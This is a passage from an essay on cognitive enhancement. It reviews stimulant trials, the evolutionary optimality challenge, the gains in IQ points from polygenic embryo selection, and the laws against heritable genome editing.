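A move means adding or removing an item. The increases for modafinil were too small to rule out chance. After taking methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after taking a placebo.

Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort by productivity, the average value gained per move. Productivity fell on all three drugs, by about as much as if the problems had become considerably harder. Part of this fall is arithmetic, since anyone who makes more moves and packs the same value gains less per move. The first full knapsack each person packed, before any rearranging, is better evidence that the quality of effort fell. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best selection, which suggests that people were searching less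 systematically.

A negative correlation in the last column of the table means that people with above-average productivity on placebo tended to be below average on the drug, and vice versa. According to Good Morning America, people in the top quarter on placebo often ended up in the bottom quarter on methylphenidate. Bowman and colleagues think the best performers lost most because their choices became more random, while weaker performers gained by spending more time.

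This reversal could partly be luck, because people who do best on one day tend to fall back towards the average on another, whatever they have taken. Luck alone would not push them below the average, so the reversal, if real, needs another explanation too. But the trial was small, and Bowman and colleagues had set no formal hypotheses in advance. It is also odd that people who did relatively well on either methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine tended to do relatively badly on the other, since the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The general finding that effort rose without better results is more secure than the reversal.

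### Chess, memory and pooled results

*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) found a similar rise in effort among chess players. In the trial, 39 men played 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to each player's strength. On different days they took two doses of modafinil (200 mg each), methylphenidate (20 mg each), caffeine (200 mg each) or a placebo. All three drugs made them think for longer, and they lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs did not improve their results.

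Modafinil and methylphenidate did improve scores once Franke and colleagues excluded games lost on time, or adjusted for game length. Klaus Lieb, who led the trial, compared the benefit to playing with the white pieces in every game. The European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, the learned society whose journal published the trial, headlined its press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), without mentioning these adjustments in the headline. Excluding games lost on time is a questionable way to compare drugs that cause such losses. A player who scores 50 points in 100 games, ten of them lost on time, scores 56% in the other 90 without having played any better. Adjusting for game length is fairer, but a trial with slower games would be a better test. The knapsack trial gives some reason to doubt that the drugs would help in slower games, because its volunteers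 had plenty of time and still did no better.

Larger collections of studies show small benefits on narrower tests. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. Methylphenidate raised performance by 0.21 standard deviations, which would put an average person on the drug ahead of about 58% of people on placebo. Modafinil raised it by 0.12, which would put that person ahead of about 55%. The estimate for dextroamphetamine was also 0.21, but was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

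Methylphenidate helped most with recalling learned material (effect size 0.43) and sustaining attention (0.42). Roberts and colleagues found no evidence that it helped people switch between tasks or update information held in mind. The researchers could not get the data from 22 further papers, many of which had reported no effect, so the true averages may be smaller. All the results come from single doses, whereas a working scientist would presumably take a drug for months or years.

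Other reviews reached similar figures. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combines 19 trials and puts the effect at 0.10, with no sign that 200 mg works better than 100 mg. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) covers 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, and found evidence that journals had published favourable results on memory more readily than unfavourable ones. It also suggests that healthy users may want energy and motivation more than better thinking, which fits the knapsack results. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

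The drugs help with some things. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, gave 48 men a placebo on one day and methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. A day after studying 72 words, the methylphenidate group recalled about 21, compared with 14 after the placebo. Caffeine shortened reaction times, but none of the drugs improved logical reasoning. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test. The men were well rested, and modafinil is more useful to people who have missed a night's sleep.

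None of these studies measured discoveries, and a gain on a memory test cannot be converted into a specific gain in research. Suppose, optimistically, that a drug permanently made every researcher 5% more productive. With the earlier values of λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the stock of knowledge would end up about 1.6% larger than without the drug, which is a year and a half of progress at 1% growth. A second gain of the same size would need a better drug. A higher dose of the same one might not help, because performance may rise with dose up to a point and then fall, as Roberts and colleagues note.

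### Why evolution has not done it already

Small benefits are less surprising if natural selection has already made most of the easy improvements. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) pose what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge for any proposed enhancement: if the change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved to be that way? Without a good answer, we should suspect that the enhancement will fail or have a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer.

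A change that would have done our ancestors more harm than good may be worthwhile now because the trade-offs are different. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy would have been dangerous, but in a rich country many people would gladly eat more in exchange for more mental energy. The size of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit.

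Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, but people want other things too. Many people value contraception, for example, though evolution would never have favoured an easy way to switch off fertility. Someone may similarly value mathematical ability far beyond what it ever contributed to survival.

People can overcome some evolutionary restrictions because they have tools and materials that evolution lacked. Bostrom and Sandberg mention giving human cells the exceptional DNA repair of *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives intense radiation. Humans had no ready way to acquire a bacterium's genes through evolution, though the extra repair would also use more energy. Evolution also could not have produced a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, because no series of mutations leads to a microchip.

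Bostrom and Sandberg thought stimulants for concentration were promising, because our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, whereas modern workers need to ignore distractions. They were more cautious about modafinil. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists understand its other functions poorly, so a drug that replaces sleep may interfere with something important.

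### Trade-offs in attention and memory

Concentration also has a drawback that matters even without predators. Someone working on a hard problem has to decide when to give up on one approach and try another. Biologists have long studied the same decision in animals that move between patches of food, and their model works for people too.

Suppose that an approach yields 1 − e^(−t/10) after t minutes, so that each extra minute adds less than the one before, and that changing to a new approach takes 5 minutes. The average yield per minute is then:

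(1 − e^(−t/10)) / (t + 5)

The average is highest when the person spends about 8.6 minutes on each approach. Staying twice as long lowers it by 13%, and staying half as long lowers it by 11%. A drug that doubled persistence would therefore improve the results of someone who normally gives up after 4.3 minutes by about 13%, but would worsen the results of someone who normally stays for 8.6 minutes by about the same percentage. The numbers are invented, but any problem with diminishing returns has a best amount of persistence if switching approaches takes time.

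The model is one possible explanation for why stimulants might help weaker performers and harm stronger ones. Bowman and colleagues' results fit that pattern, as does the finding by Delia Randall and colleagues (2005) that modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQs. But the model does not fully explain the knapsack trial, because excessive persistence would not make a person's first attempt more random.

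It also gives a reason to expect small effects. The curve is almost flat near the best value, so someone who persists 20% longer than the ideal loses only about 1%. If evolution has brought most people close to the best balance, a mild drug will make little difference to them, and a strong one is likely to do harm.

Other trade-offs are between abilities. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria (1968) described a man with an almost limitless memory for lists who had trouble remembering faces, because every change of expression looked new to him. A less complete memory may make it easier to notice what matters. One case cannot prove a general rule. Repantis and colleagues looked for losses in other abilities and found none, but with only 16 men per drug, they could easily have missed a small loss.

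### Which enhancements the challenge counts against

The challenge is hardest to answer for a drug that slightly changes the amount of a chemical the brain already makes. Small mutations can presumably do the same, so natural selection has had many chances to favor the change. If more dopamine activity improved thinking in every situation and had no drawbacks, most people would probably have it already. The same reasoning applies to any pill that is said to improve memory without drawbacks.

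The challenge of explaining why humans did not already evolve an enhancement is weaker for enhancements aimed at particular people. Natural selection acts on whole populations over many generations and leaves individuals far from any ideal, so methylphenidate can help people with ADHD even if it does little for others. The large inherited differences between people, which embryo selection would exploit, are another sign that not everyone is at an optimum. The challenge barely applies to tools outside the body, such as libraries and computers, because nobody would expect humans to have evolved them. The brain's evolved compromises also do not limit a machine that engineers design from scratch.

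Bostrom and Sandberg offer the challenge as a rule of thumb, and it works better as a warning than as a recommendation. Almost anyone can think of a reason why a trait was less useful on the savannah, and such explanations are hard to check. Even a correct explanation covers only part of what matters. Bostrom and Sandberg were right that a drug could improve concentration, since methylphenidate helps people sustain attention in laboratory tests. But in the knapsack trial, people on the same drug worked for longer without packing the knapsack any better.

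## Embryo selection for intelligence

Full siblings differ in IQ by about 12 points on average, partly because each child inherits a different random half of each parent's DNA. Embryo selection makes use of those genetic differences. Couples who conceive by in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos, and some companies now offer to predict which would become the most intelligent child. Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge is to explain why evolution has not already made a proposed improvement. This is easy for embryo selection, because the chosen child carries only variants that the parents already have, and ordinary reproduction regularly produces such children by chance.

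### From egg to choice

The procedure adds DNA testing and scoring to an ordinary IVF cycle:

1. Hormone injections make many eggs mature at once. Doctors collect the eggs and fertilize them in a laboratory.
2. Five or six days later, an embryologist removes a few cells from the outer layer of each surviving embryo, which would mostly become the placenta, and freezes the embryo.
3. A laboratory genotypes the cells, which means reading the DNA at many places where people commonly differ. A few cells contain very little DNA, so the reading has gaps, but software can fill in most of them from the parents' DNA.
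4. The company calculates a score for each embryo.
5. The parents choose, and the clinic thaws that embryo and transfers it to the womb.

Herasight, one of these companies, says its software lets clinics do this without a laboratory that specializes in genotyping embryos.

The score is a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants, each of small effect. In its simplest form it is a sum:

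score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each b is the estimated effect of one copy. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

### How many points

The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is:

gain = i(n) × ρ × σ

- i(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.
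- ρ (rho) is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. In the whole population it is 15, and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so σ = 15 × √(1 − 0.5) = 10.6.

With ten embryos and ρ = 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 4.9 points.

ρ should be measured among siblings, because a score can predict differences between strangers for reasons that don't help in choosing between embryos. For example, people with similar DNA tend to live in similar places and circumstances, and parents' genes affect the home they provide. Siblings share these influences. Emily Merchant, who studies the history of this research, told a UC Davis magazine that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. Variance explained is ρ squared, so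 the correlation falls from 0.39 to 0.22. A company that used the correlation for unrelated people would overstate the gain from selection by about 70%.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) gave a much higher figure of about 11.5 points for the best of ten. They assumed an ideal score that captures every additive genetic effect. They took these effects to account for at most half of the variance in IQ, with half of that variance lying between siblings. A quarter of the variance corresponds to half of the standard deviation, or 7.5 points, and 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5. This is equivalent to setting ρ to 0.71 in the formula.

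Real polygenic scores rely mostly on common variants, which capture only part of the genetic effect. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, therefore estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points, and about 3 with the best score then available.

### Claims and checks

In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues published the first prominent academic estimate, in the journal *Cell*. They expected a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten, which implies a ρ of about 0.2. They also looked at height in 28 large families with adult children, and found that the child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

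Companies now claim larger gains. In 2025, Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In September 2026, the start-up Nucleus Genomics released a set of scores called Vitruvian and advertised 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who did not select would get an average embryo, not the lowest, so the gain from selecting is half the gap, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

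Those figures follow from the accuracy that Nucleus reports. Its score explains about 19% of the variance between siblings, so ρ is about 0.44, and the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five. The 19% is doubtful. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, which measures intelligence with a verbal and numerical test lasting a few minutes. People's results on such a short test vary from one occasion to the next, so the company adjusted its figure upwards to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. The adjustment is standard, and parents presumably care more about ability than about one short test. Without it, though, ρ falls to about 0.34 and the gain from ten embryos to about 5.5 points, if the test's reliability is about 0.6, as published estimates suggest.

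Herasight reports a similar correlation among siblings, about 0.45 after the same kind of adjustment. The similarity between the two companies' figures mildly supports both, although both companies relied heavily on the UK Biobank. Herasight has published its testing methods but keeps secret how it calculates its score, so outside researchers cannot confirm the score's accuracy.

The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, examined Nucleus's claims shortly before the Vitruvian launch and recommended that the company stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the most intelligent. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), the watchdog reasoned that an average benefit in a large group does not show that a test can reliably rank the four or five embryos of a real couple. Nucleus disagreed and said it would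 appeal.

Embryo selection can raise average IQ, although parents will often not pick the embryo that would have had the highest IQ. Even if ρ is 0.44, the higher-scoring of two siblings has the higher IQ only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If parents pick the highest-scoring of five embryos, there is roughly a 30% chance that the child's IQ will be below the average their embryos would have reached. The watchdog was right to object to a promise about a particular child, but its objection doesn't apply to the average gain.

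Only tests on selected children could check the gain directly, and these children are still too young for a convincing comparison. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that there were only hundreds of children worldwide in 2025 born after such embryo screening, the oldest just over five. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, calls the technique experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US professional body for fertility doctors, concluded in ASRM (2025) that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening even for disease. Its ethics committee adds in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that selecting for nonmedical traits is outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

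### Losses between the laboratory and the birth

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child. In practice, even an embryo with a normal set of chromosomes leads to a birth only a little more than half the time, and other embryos do so less often. When a transfer fails, the parents move on to their second choice. The table shows the expected gain in IQ points for four values of ρ. The last two columns assume that each embryo has a 50% chance of leading to a birth and that the clinic transfers embryos in order of score until a child is born.

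| Score | ρ | 5 embryos, all viable | 10 embryos, all viable | 5 embryos, 50% chance each | 10 embryos, 50% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Worked example | 0.30 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Nucleus's claim, 2026 | 0.44 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's ideal score | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

For a couple with five embryos, the advertised 14 points therefore shrink to about 3, even if the company's accuracy figure is correct. Many couples have fewer than five, especially when the woman is over 40, and a couple with only one embryo can't select at all.

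Embryologists normally rank embryos by appearance to judge which are most likely to lead to a birth. A couple who choose by polygenic score instead may have to pass over the embryo with the best chance. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared the two methods, using scores for breast cancer risk in embryos from couples already having genetic tests. The embryos chosen typically differed by only about 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and it is unknown whether that would affect a child's health.

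Most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight. If they give equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated health score, the expected gain in each falls by a factor of √2, which lowers the IQ gain from 4.9 points to 3.5. They cannot easily avoid this loss by ruling out only the unhealthiest embryo. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* summarizes research in which excluding high-risk embryos hardly reduced disease. Choosing the embryo at lowest risk sometimes reduced disease by close to half, but that requires selecting on one disease alone.

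The same genetic variant can affect several traits, so selecting for one can change others. MeteoWeb mentions analyses that link selection for educational success to a higher rate of bipolar disorder. A score for education differs from one for intelligence, since staying in school also depends on personality and circumstances. Herasight reports that its intelligence score correlates mostly with favourable traits, and that the higher-scoring sibling tends to be slightly healthier and less neurotic. This is somewhat reassuring, but a noticeable increase in a rare illness could go undetected in a few thousand pairs of siblings.

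A score's accuracy also depends on ancestry. Most of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. These patterns of inheritance differ between populations, so a score developed in one population predicts less well in another. If ρ is half as large for a couple, their gain is also half as large. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, and Merchant says that the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* makes the same criticism of polygenic scores in general.

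### What a 5-point shift would do to discovery

Even a gain of a few IQ points might matter for science because it would greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. Under a normal curve with a mean of 100, about 1,350 people in a million have an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 5 points, about 3,830 would, or 2.8 times as many. Important discoveries would not necessarily increase by the same factor, even if people in that range make most of them.

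The 2.8-fold increase assumes that every child is selected, but only about one American birth in 40 follows IVF. If all of those children gained 5 points and nobody else did, the number of Americans above 145 would rise by less than 5%. Even with universal selection, the factor would be slightly below 2.8, because picking the top-scoring embryo from every batch reduces the variation between people and leaves fewer of them at the extremes. With ten embryos per couple and ρ at 0.3, it would be about 2.5.

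A more basic problem is that the 145 line is arbitrary. The people newly above it would otherwise have scored between 140 and 145, and they have gained the same 5 points as everyone else. Discoveries would rise 2.8-fold only if people below the line made none and people above it all made equally many. If the number of discoveries a person makes instead doubles with every 15 IQ points, a 5-point shift raises everyone's output by 26%. For a 2.8-fold rise, output would have to increase 23-fold with every 15 points.

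Scientific and inventive output may rise fairly steeply with intelligence. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) followed Americans who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics as children, and found that the higher scorers within that group later earned more patents and published more science. But the higher scorers may also have had more interest in mathematics or better teachers, and choosing embryos by a polygenic score for a short reasoning test would not necessarily select for either. The Flynn effect is another reason for caution, because that rise in average test scores brought no obvious surge in discoveries.

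With the earlier values of λ = 1 and β = 3.1, if every researcher achieved 26% more, the stock of knowledge would eventually be about 8% larger, or seven to eight years ahead of where it would otherwise be. This level effect would start late, because a child from an embryo chosen in 2026 will not reach 29, the average age at first patent in Jones's data, until about 2056.

### A loop that takes a generation

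Selection could be part of a self-improving loop if the selected children grew up to improve the method, so that their own children gained more. Each round of that loop would take close to 30 years. If every couple in a country used selection in every generation and gained 5 IQ points each time, it would add about 0.8% a year to effective research effort, assuming that effort doubles with every 15 points. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that research effort in the United States must grow by about 5.3% a year to keep economic growth steady.

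The loop also has little room to accelerate. Better scientists could raise ρ, but not above about 0.7 if Shulman and Bostrom's assumption about genetic effects is right. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the effect of common variants. If that share holds among siblings, a perfect score for common variants would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 7 points to only about 9. Chalmers's proportionality thesis would fail here, because a much cleverer generation would still be choosing among embryos that differ by the same limited amount.

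So far, embryo selection has improved much faster than people can grow up. If the companies' figures are right, the expected gain in intelligence from choosing among five embryos roughly doubled between 2019 and 2026. Researchers who had not themselves been selected as embryos achieved this with larger databases and better statistics.

Choosing from more embryos increases the gain, but each additional embryo adds less. At ρ = 0.3, the best of ten gains 4.9 IQ points, the best of 100 gains 8.0 and the best of 1,000 gains 10.3. Couples could have hundreds of embryos only if laboratories could make eggs from ordinary body cells, a technique called in vitro gametogenesis. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Anomaly names this technique as a priority because the small number of embryos per IVF cycle limits the benefit of even an accurate score.

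The same technique would make iterated embryo selection possible. Carl Shulman first described it in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, and developed it with Bostrom in their 2014 paper. A laboratory would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought a round might take six months or less, so five rounds would take about two and a half years instead of nearly 150. They estimated that choosing one embryo in ten for five rounds would gain less than 65 IQ points, again assuming an ideal genetic score.

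A real score would probably do much worse. Each round reshuffles the DNA, which gradually separates the variants in the score from the nearby ones that affect the brain, so ρ would fall. The embryos would also become more alike as the favourable variants spread, leaving less variation to select on. Crossing the descendants of a few founders would bring together two copies of harmful recessive variants, so the laboratory would need embryos from many families. Nobody has lived with a score as high as the final embryo's, so researchers would be guessing that effects measured in ordinary people still add up at such high scores. An error in the score could build up unnoticed over all five rounds, because none of the embryos in between would grow into people whose intelligence could be tested.

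Nobody can yet carry out even one round in humans. Katsuhiko Hayashi, Mitinori Saitou and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had bred healthy mice from eggs grown entirely in a dish from stem cells, but human eggs take much longer to mature and have proved far harder to make. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got the eggs to discard about half of the chromosomes. Fewer than one in ten of the fertilized eggs developed for six days, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg for every egg it produces. Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into eggs. Editing an embryo's DNA would make repeated rounds unnecessary, but there are technical obstacles and legal bans.

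Iterated selection would also leave the loop's generation time almost unchanged. The intermediate generations exist only as embryos, so they cannot improve the method for the next round. Five rounds would produce a much larger gain in intelligence from one generation of scientists to the next, but the resulting children would still need more than two decades to grow up and train before they could work on a better method.

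## The prohibition of heritable genome editing

Embryo selection can only choose among the variants that the two parents carry. Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change, would not have that limit. Its prohibition is the clearest case of a rule that stops people from modifying themselves. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries, of which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it.

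### The births of 2018

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team injected the couples' newly fertilized eggs with CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme with a guide molecule that leads it to a chosen stretch of DNA, where it cuts both strands. The cell often loses or adds a few DNA letters when it repairs the cut, which disables the gene. The team targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells. Some people inherit two copies of a version that lacks 32 letters, one from each parent, and strongly resist infection.

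Twin girls were born in 2018, but neither had the version of the gene known to protect against HIV. According to data He Jiankui later presented, one girl had new, untested changes in both copies of the gene, and the other still had one normal copy, so she probably gained little protection. The girls also had little need for protection, because clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child.

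The journalist Antonio Regalado found the project's entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials and published the story in November 2018. He Jiankui then announced the births in online videos and defended his work at a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, where he mentioned another pregnancy. A third child was born in 2019.

The experiment may also have enhanced the girls' cognition by accident. Miou Zhou, Alcino Silva and colleagues reported in 2016 that mice with less CCR5 learned and remembered better. When someone asked about this in Hong Kong, He Jiankui said that the finding needed independent confirmation and that he opposed editing for enhancement. Nobody knows whether the edits affected the girls' memory.

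China's 2003 ethics guidelines prohibited what He Jiankui had done but contained no penalties (Library of Congress, 2018), and the rules on assisted reproduction provided for a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,300. Prosecutors therefore relied on an older offence, practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. He had also forged ethics approvals, according to China Daily (2020), and received a lifetime ban from research in the field.

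### How the rules work

The oldest international rule is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine. It allows interventions in the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore rules out genetic enhancement, even in an adult who will never have children, and heritable editing, even to prevent a fatal disease. The treaty binds only the roughly 30 states that have ratified it, and each must set its own penalties. Germany and the United Kingdom never signed, but both have national laws against heritable editing. The University of Cambridge, where researchers edit embryos for basic science, confirms that British law does not currently permit clinical use.

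The United States relies on a clause in its budget to prevent heritable genome editing. Anyone who wants to test a new biological product in people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never start. Starting a pregnancy with such an embryo without the agency's permission would break ordinary drug law.

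This arrangement is less permanent than a criminal ban, because Congress has to renew the clause every year. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The clause does not restrict laboratory work. A separate budget clause, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but Zou and colleagues note that most states allow such experiments with private funds.

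After the scandal, China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos in people or animals, as Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* reports. The law took effect in March 2021 and carries a sentence of up to seven years in prison, according to China Daily. It covers only implantation, so scientists may still edit embryos in a dish. Chinese guidelines from 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible for now, but list conditions under which China might consider it: a solution to the safety problems, a full comparison with the alternatives and broad social consensus.

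Elsewhere the law is unclear. In 2025, South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew the section on heritable editing from the country's 2024 research guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. Lawyers disagree about whether the section of the country's health law that prohibits reproductive cloning also covers editing. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* argues that people in such disputes often interpret legal texts to suit their political positions. At a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar proposed treating heritable editing as part of the reproductive freedom that the constitution protects, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the meeting reached no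 decision.

### A call for ten years, and the companies

In May 2025, three organizations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their field treats patients by editing cells in ways that their children do not inherit, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments too. The organizations wanted stronger legal bans as well as practical obstacles. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes obstacles such as denying academic and financial rewards to researchers who pursue unsanctioned work and restricting their access to equipment and materials. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force.

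Investors were meanwhile funding heritable editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American start-ups that became known in 2025 for plans to pursue it: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive has raised $30 million from backers who include Sam Altman, and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to press reports cited in Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says that it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering a trial. The three organizations behind the earlier call repeated it in November 2025. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they asked for safety data from several generations of monkeys or apes before anyone goes further, which would take many years.

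Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie wants enough evidence to persuade Congress to drop the budget clause. She says the company is interested only in healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, does not believe the companies and thinks they are really in the business of "baby improvement".

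By late 2026, the moratorium was still only a recommendation, and no company had announced a pregnancy. The ethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

### What editors still cannot do

Scientists would have trouble making an enhanced child even if it were legal. CRISPR-Cas9 is poorly suited to editing embryos because it cuts both strands of DNA, and embryos often fail to repair the break. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried it about ten years ago, the embryos lost large pieces of chromosomes, and sometimes whole ones.

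Base editing is gentler than CRISPR-Cas9 because it changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Egli's team used it on newly fertilized human eggs and followed the embryos for six or seven days. In some experiments, the intended change reached every cell and development looked normal. But Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* also reports large deletions, which were much rarer than with CRISPR-Cas9, and unwanted changes elsewhere in the genome that could disrupt a healthy gene. Egli concluded that the method is not yet safe for clinical use.

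The team's preprint had sounded more hopeful. Its title included the words "without chromosomal alterations" (*Article Watch, August 2026*, 2026), and news outlets reported "startling precision" before other scientists had reviewed it. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticized the early release and the coverage for making the technique look safer than the evidence warranted. The version *Nature* published in September 2026 included the deletions.

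Another problem is mosaicism, in which an embryo has some cells with the edit and some without it, or cells with different edits. It arises when the editor is still working after the egg has begun to divide. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, a Cambridge study, found that individual mouse embryos had the intended change in 82% of their DNA copies on average. A clinic cannot rule out mosaicism by testing, because examining every cell would destroy the embryo. If 10% of cells lack the edit and a clinic removes five at random, it will see only edited cells 59% of the time. The chance of a mistake may be higher, because clinics take cells from the part that mostly becomes the placenta.

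These problems might be tolerable for a disease caused by one DNA letter, but intelligence is a much harder target because it depends on thousands of variants with small effects. Suppose that 10,000 equally common and equally strong variants account for half of the variance in IQ. Each copy of a favorable variant would then raise a child's expected IQ by about 0.15 points, so a 5-point gain would take about 33 edits. If each edit carried an independent 2% risk of serious damage, 33 edits would carry a 49% risk.

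Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does. Most variants in a polygenic score only mark a nearby variant that has the effect. A marker is enough for choosing an embryo, but editing it would achieve nothing. If only one edit in three hit a variant that affects the brain, the same 5 points would take 100 edits, and about 13% of embryos would escape damage. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an editor good enough for a single-gene disease could still be useless for enhancement.

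Some common diseases fall in between. Peter Visscher, Julian Savulescu and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2025 that about ten edits could greatly reduce the risk of conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, if editing were accurate and scientists knew which variants to change. Alzheimer's has at least one common variant with a large effect, but nobody has found one for intelligence.

### Whether to limit enhancement at all

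Better technology would remove these objections, but it would not settle whether people should use it to become more intelligent. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008, and at greater length in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that cognitive enhancement alone would be dangerous. They observe that it is easier to do great harm than great good. A driver can kill several people in a minute, but few people ever get to save as many. As knowledge grows, smaller groups gain the power to kill millions, for instance with an engineered virus. Human moral instincts evolved in small communities and give little weight to strangers or the distant future. They conclude that faster progress in knowledge increases the danger unless people's moral character also improves.

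Even if very few people would cause a catastrophe, the risk can be large when many are able to. If N people can cause one and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, the yearly risk is 0.1% with 1,000 capable people and almost 10% with 100,000. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, moral enhancement would have to make each of the 100,000 people about a hundred times less likely to act. It would also have to reach the people least likely to volunteer for it, and Persson and Savulescu admit that no such treatment exists.

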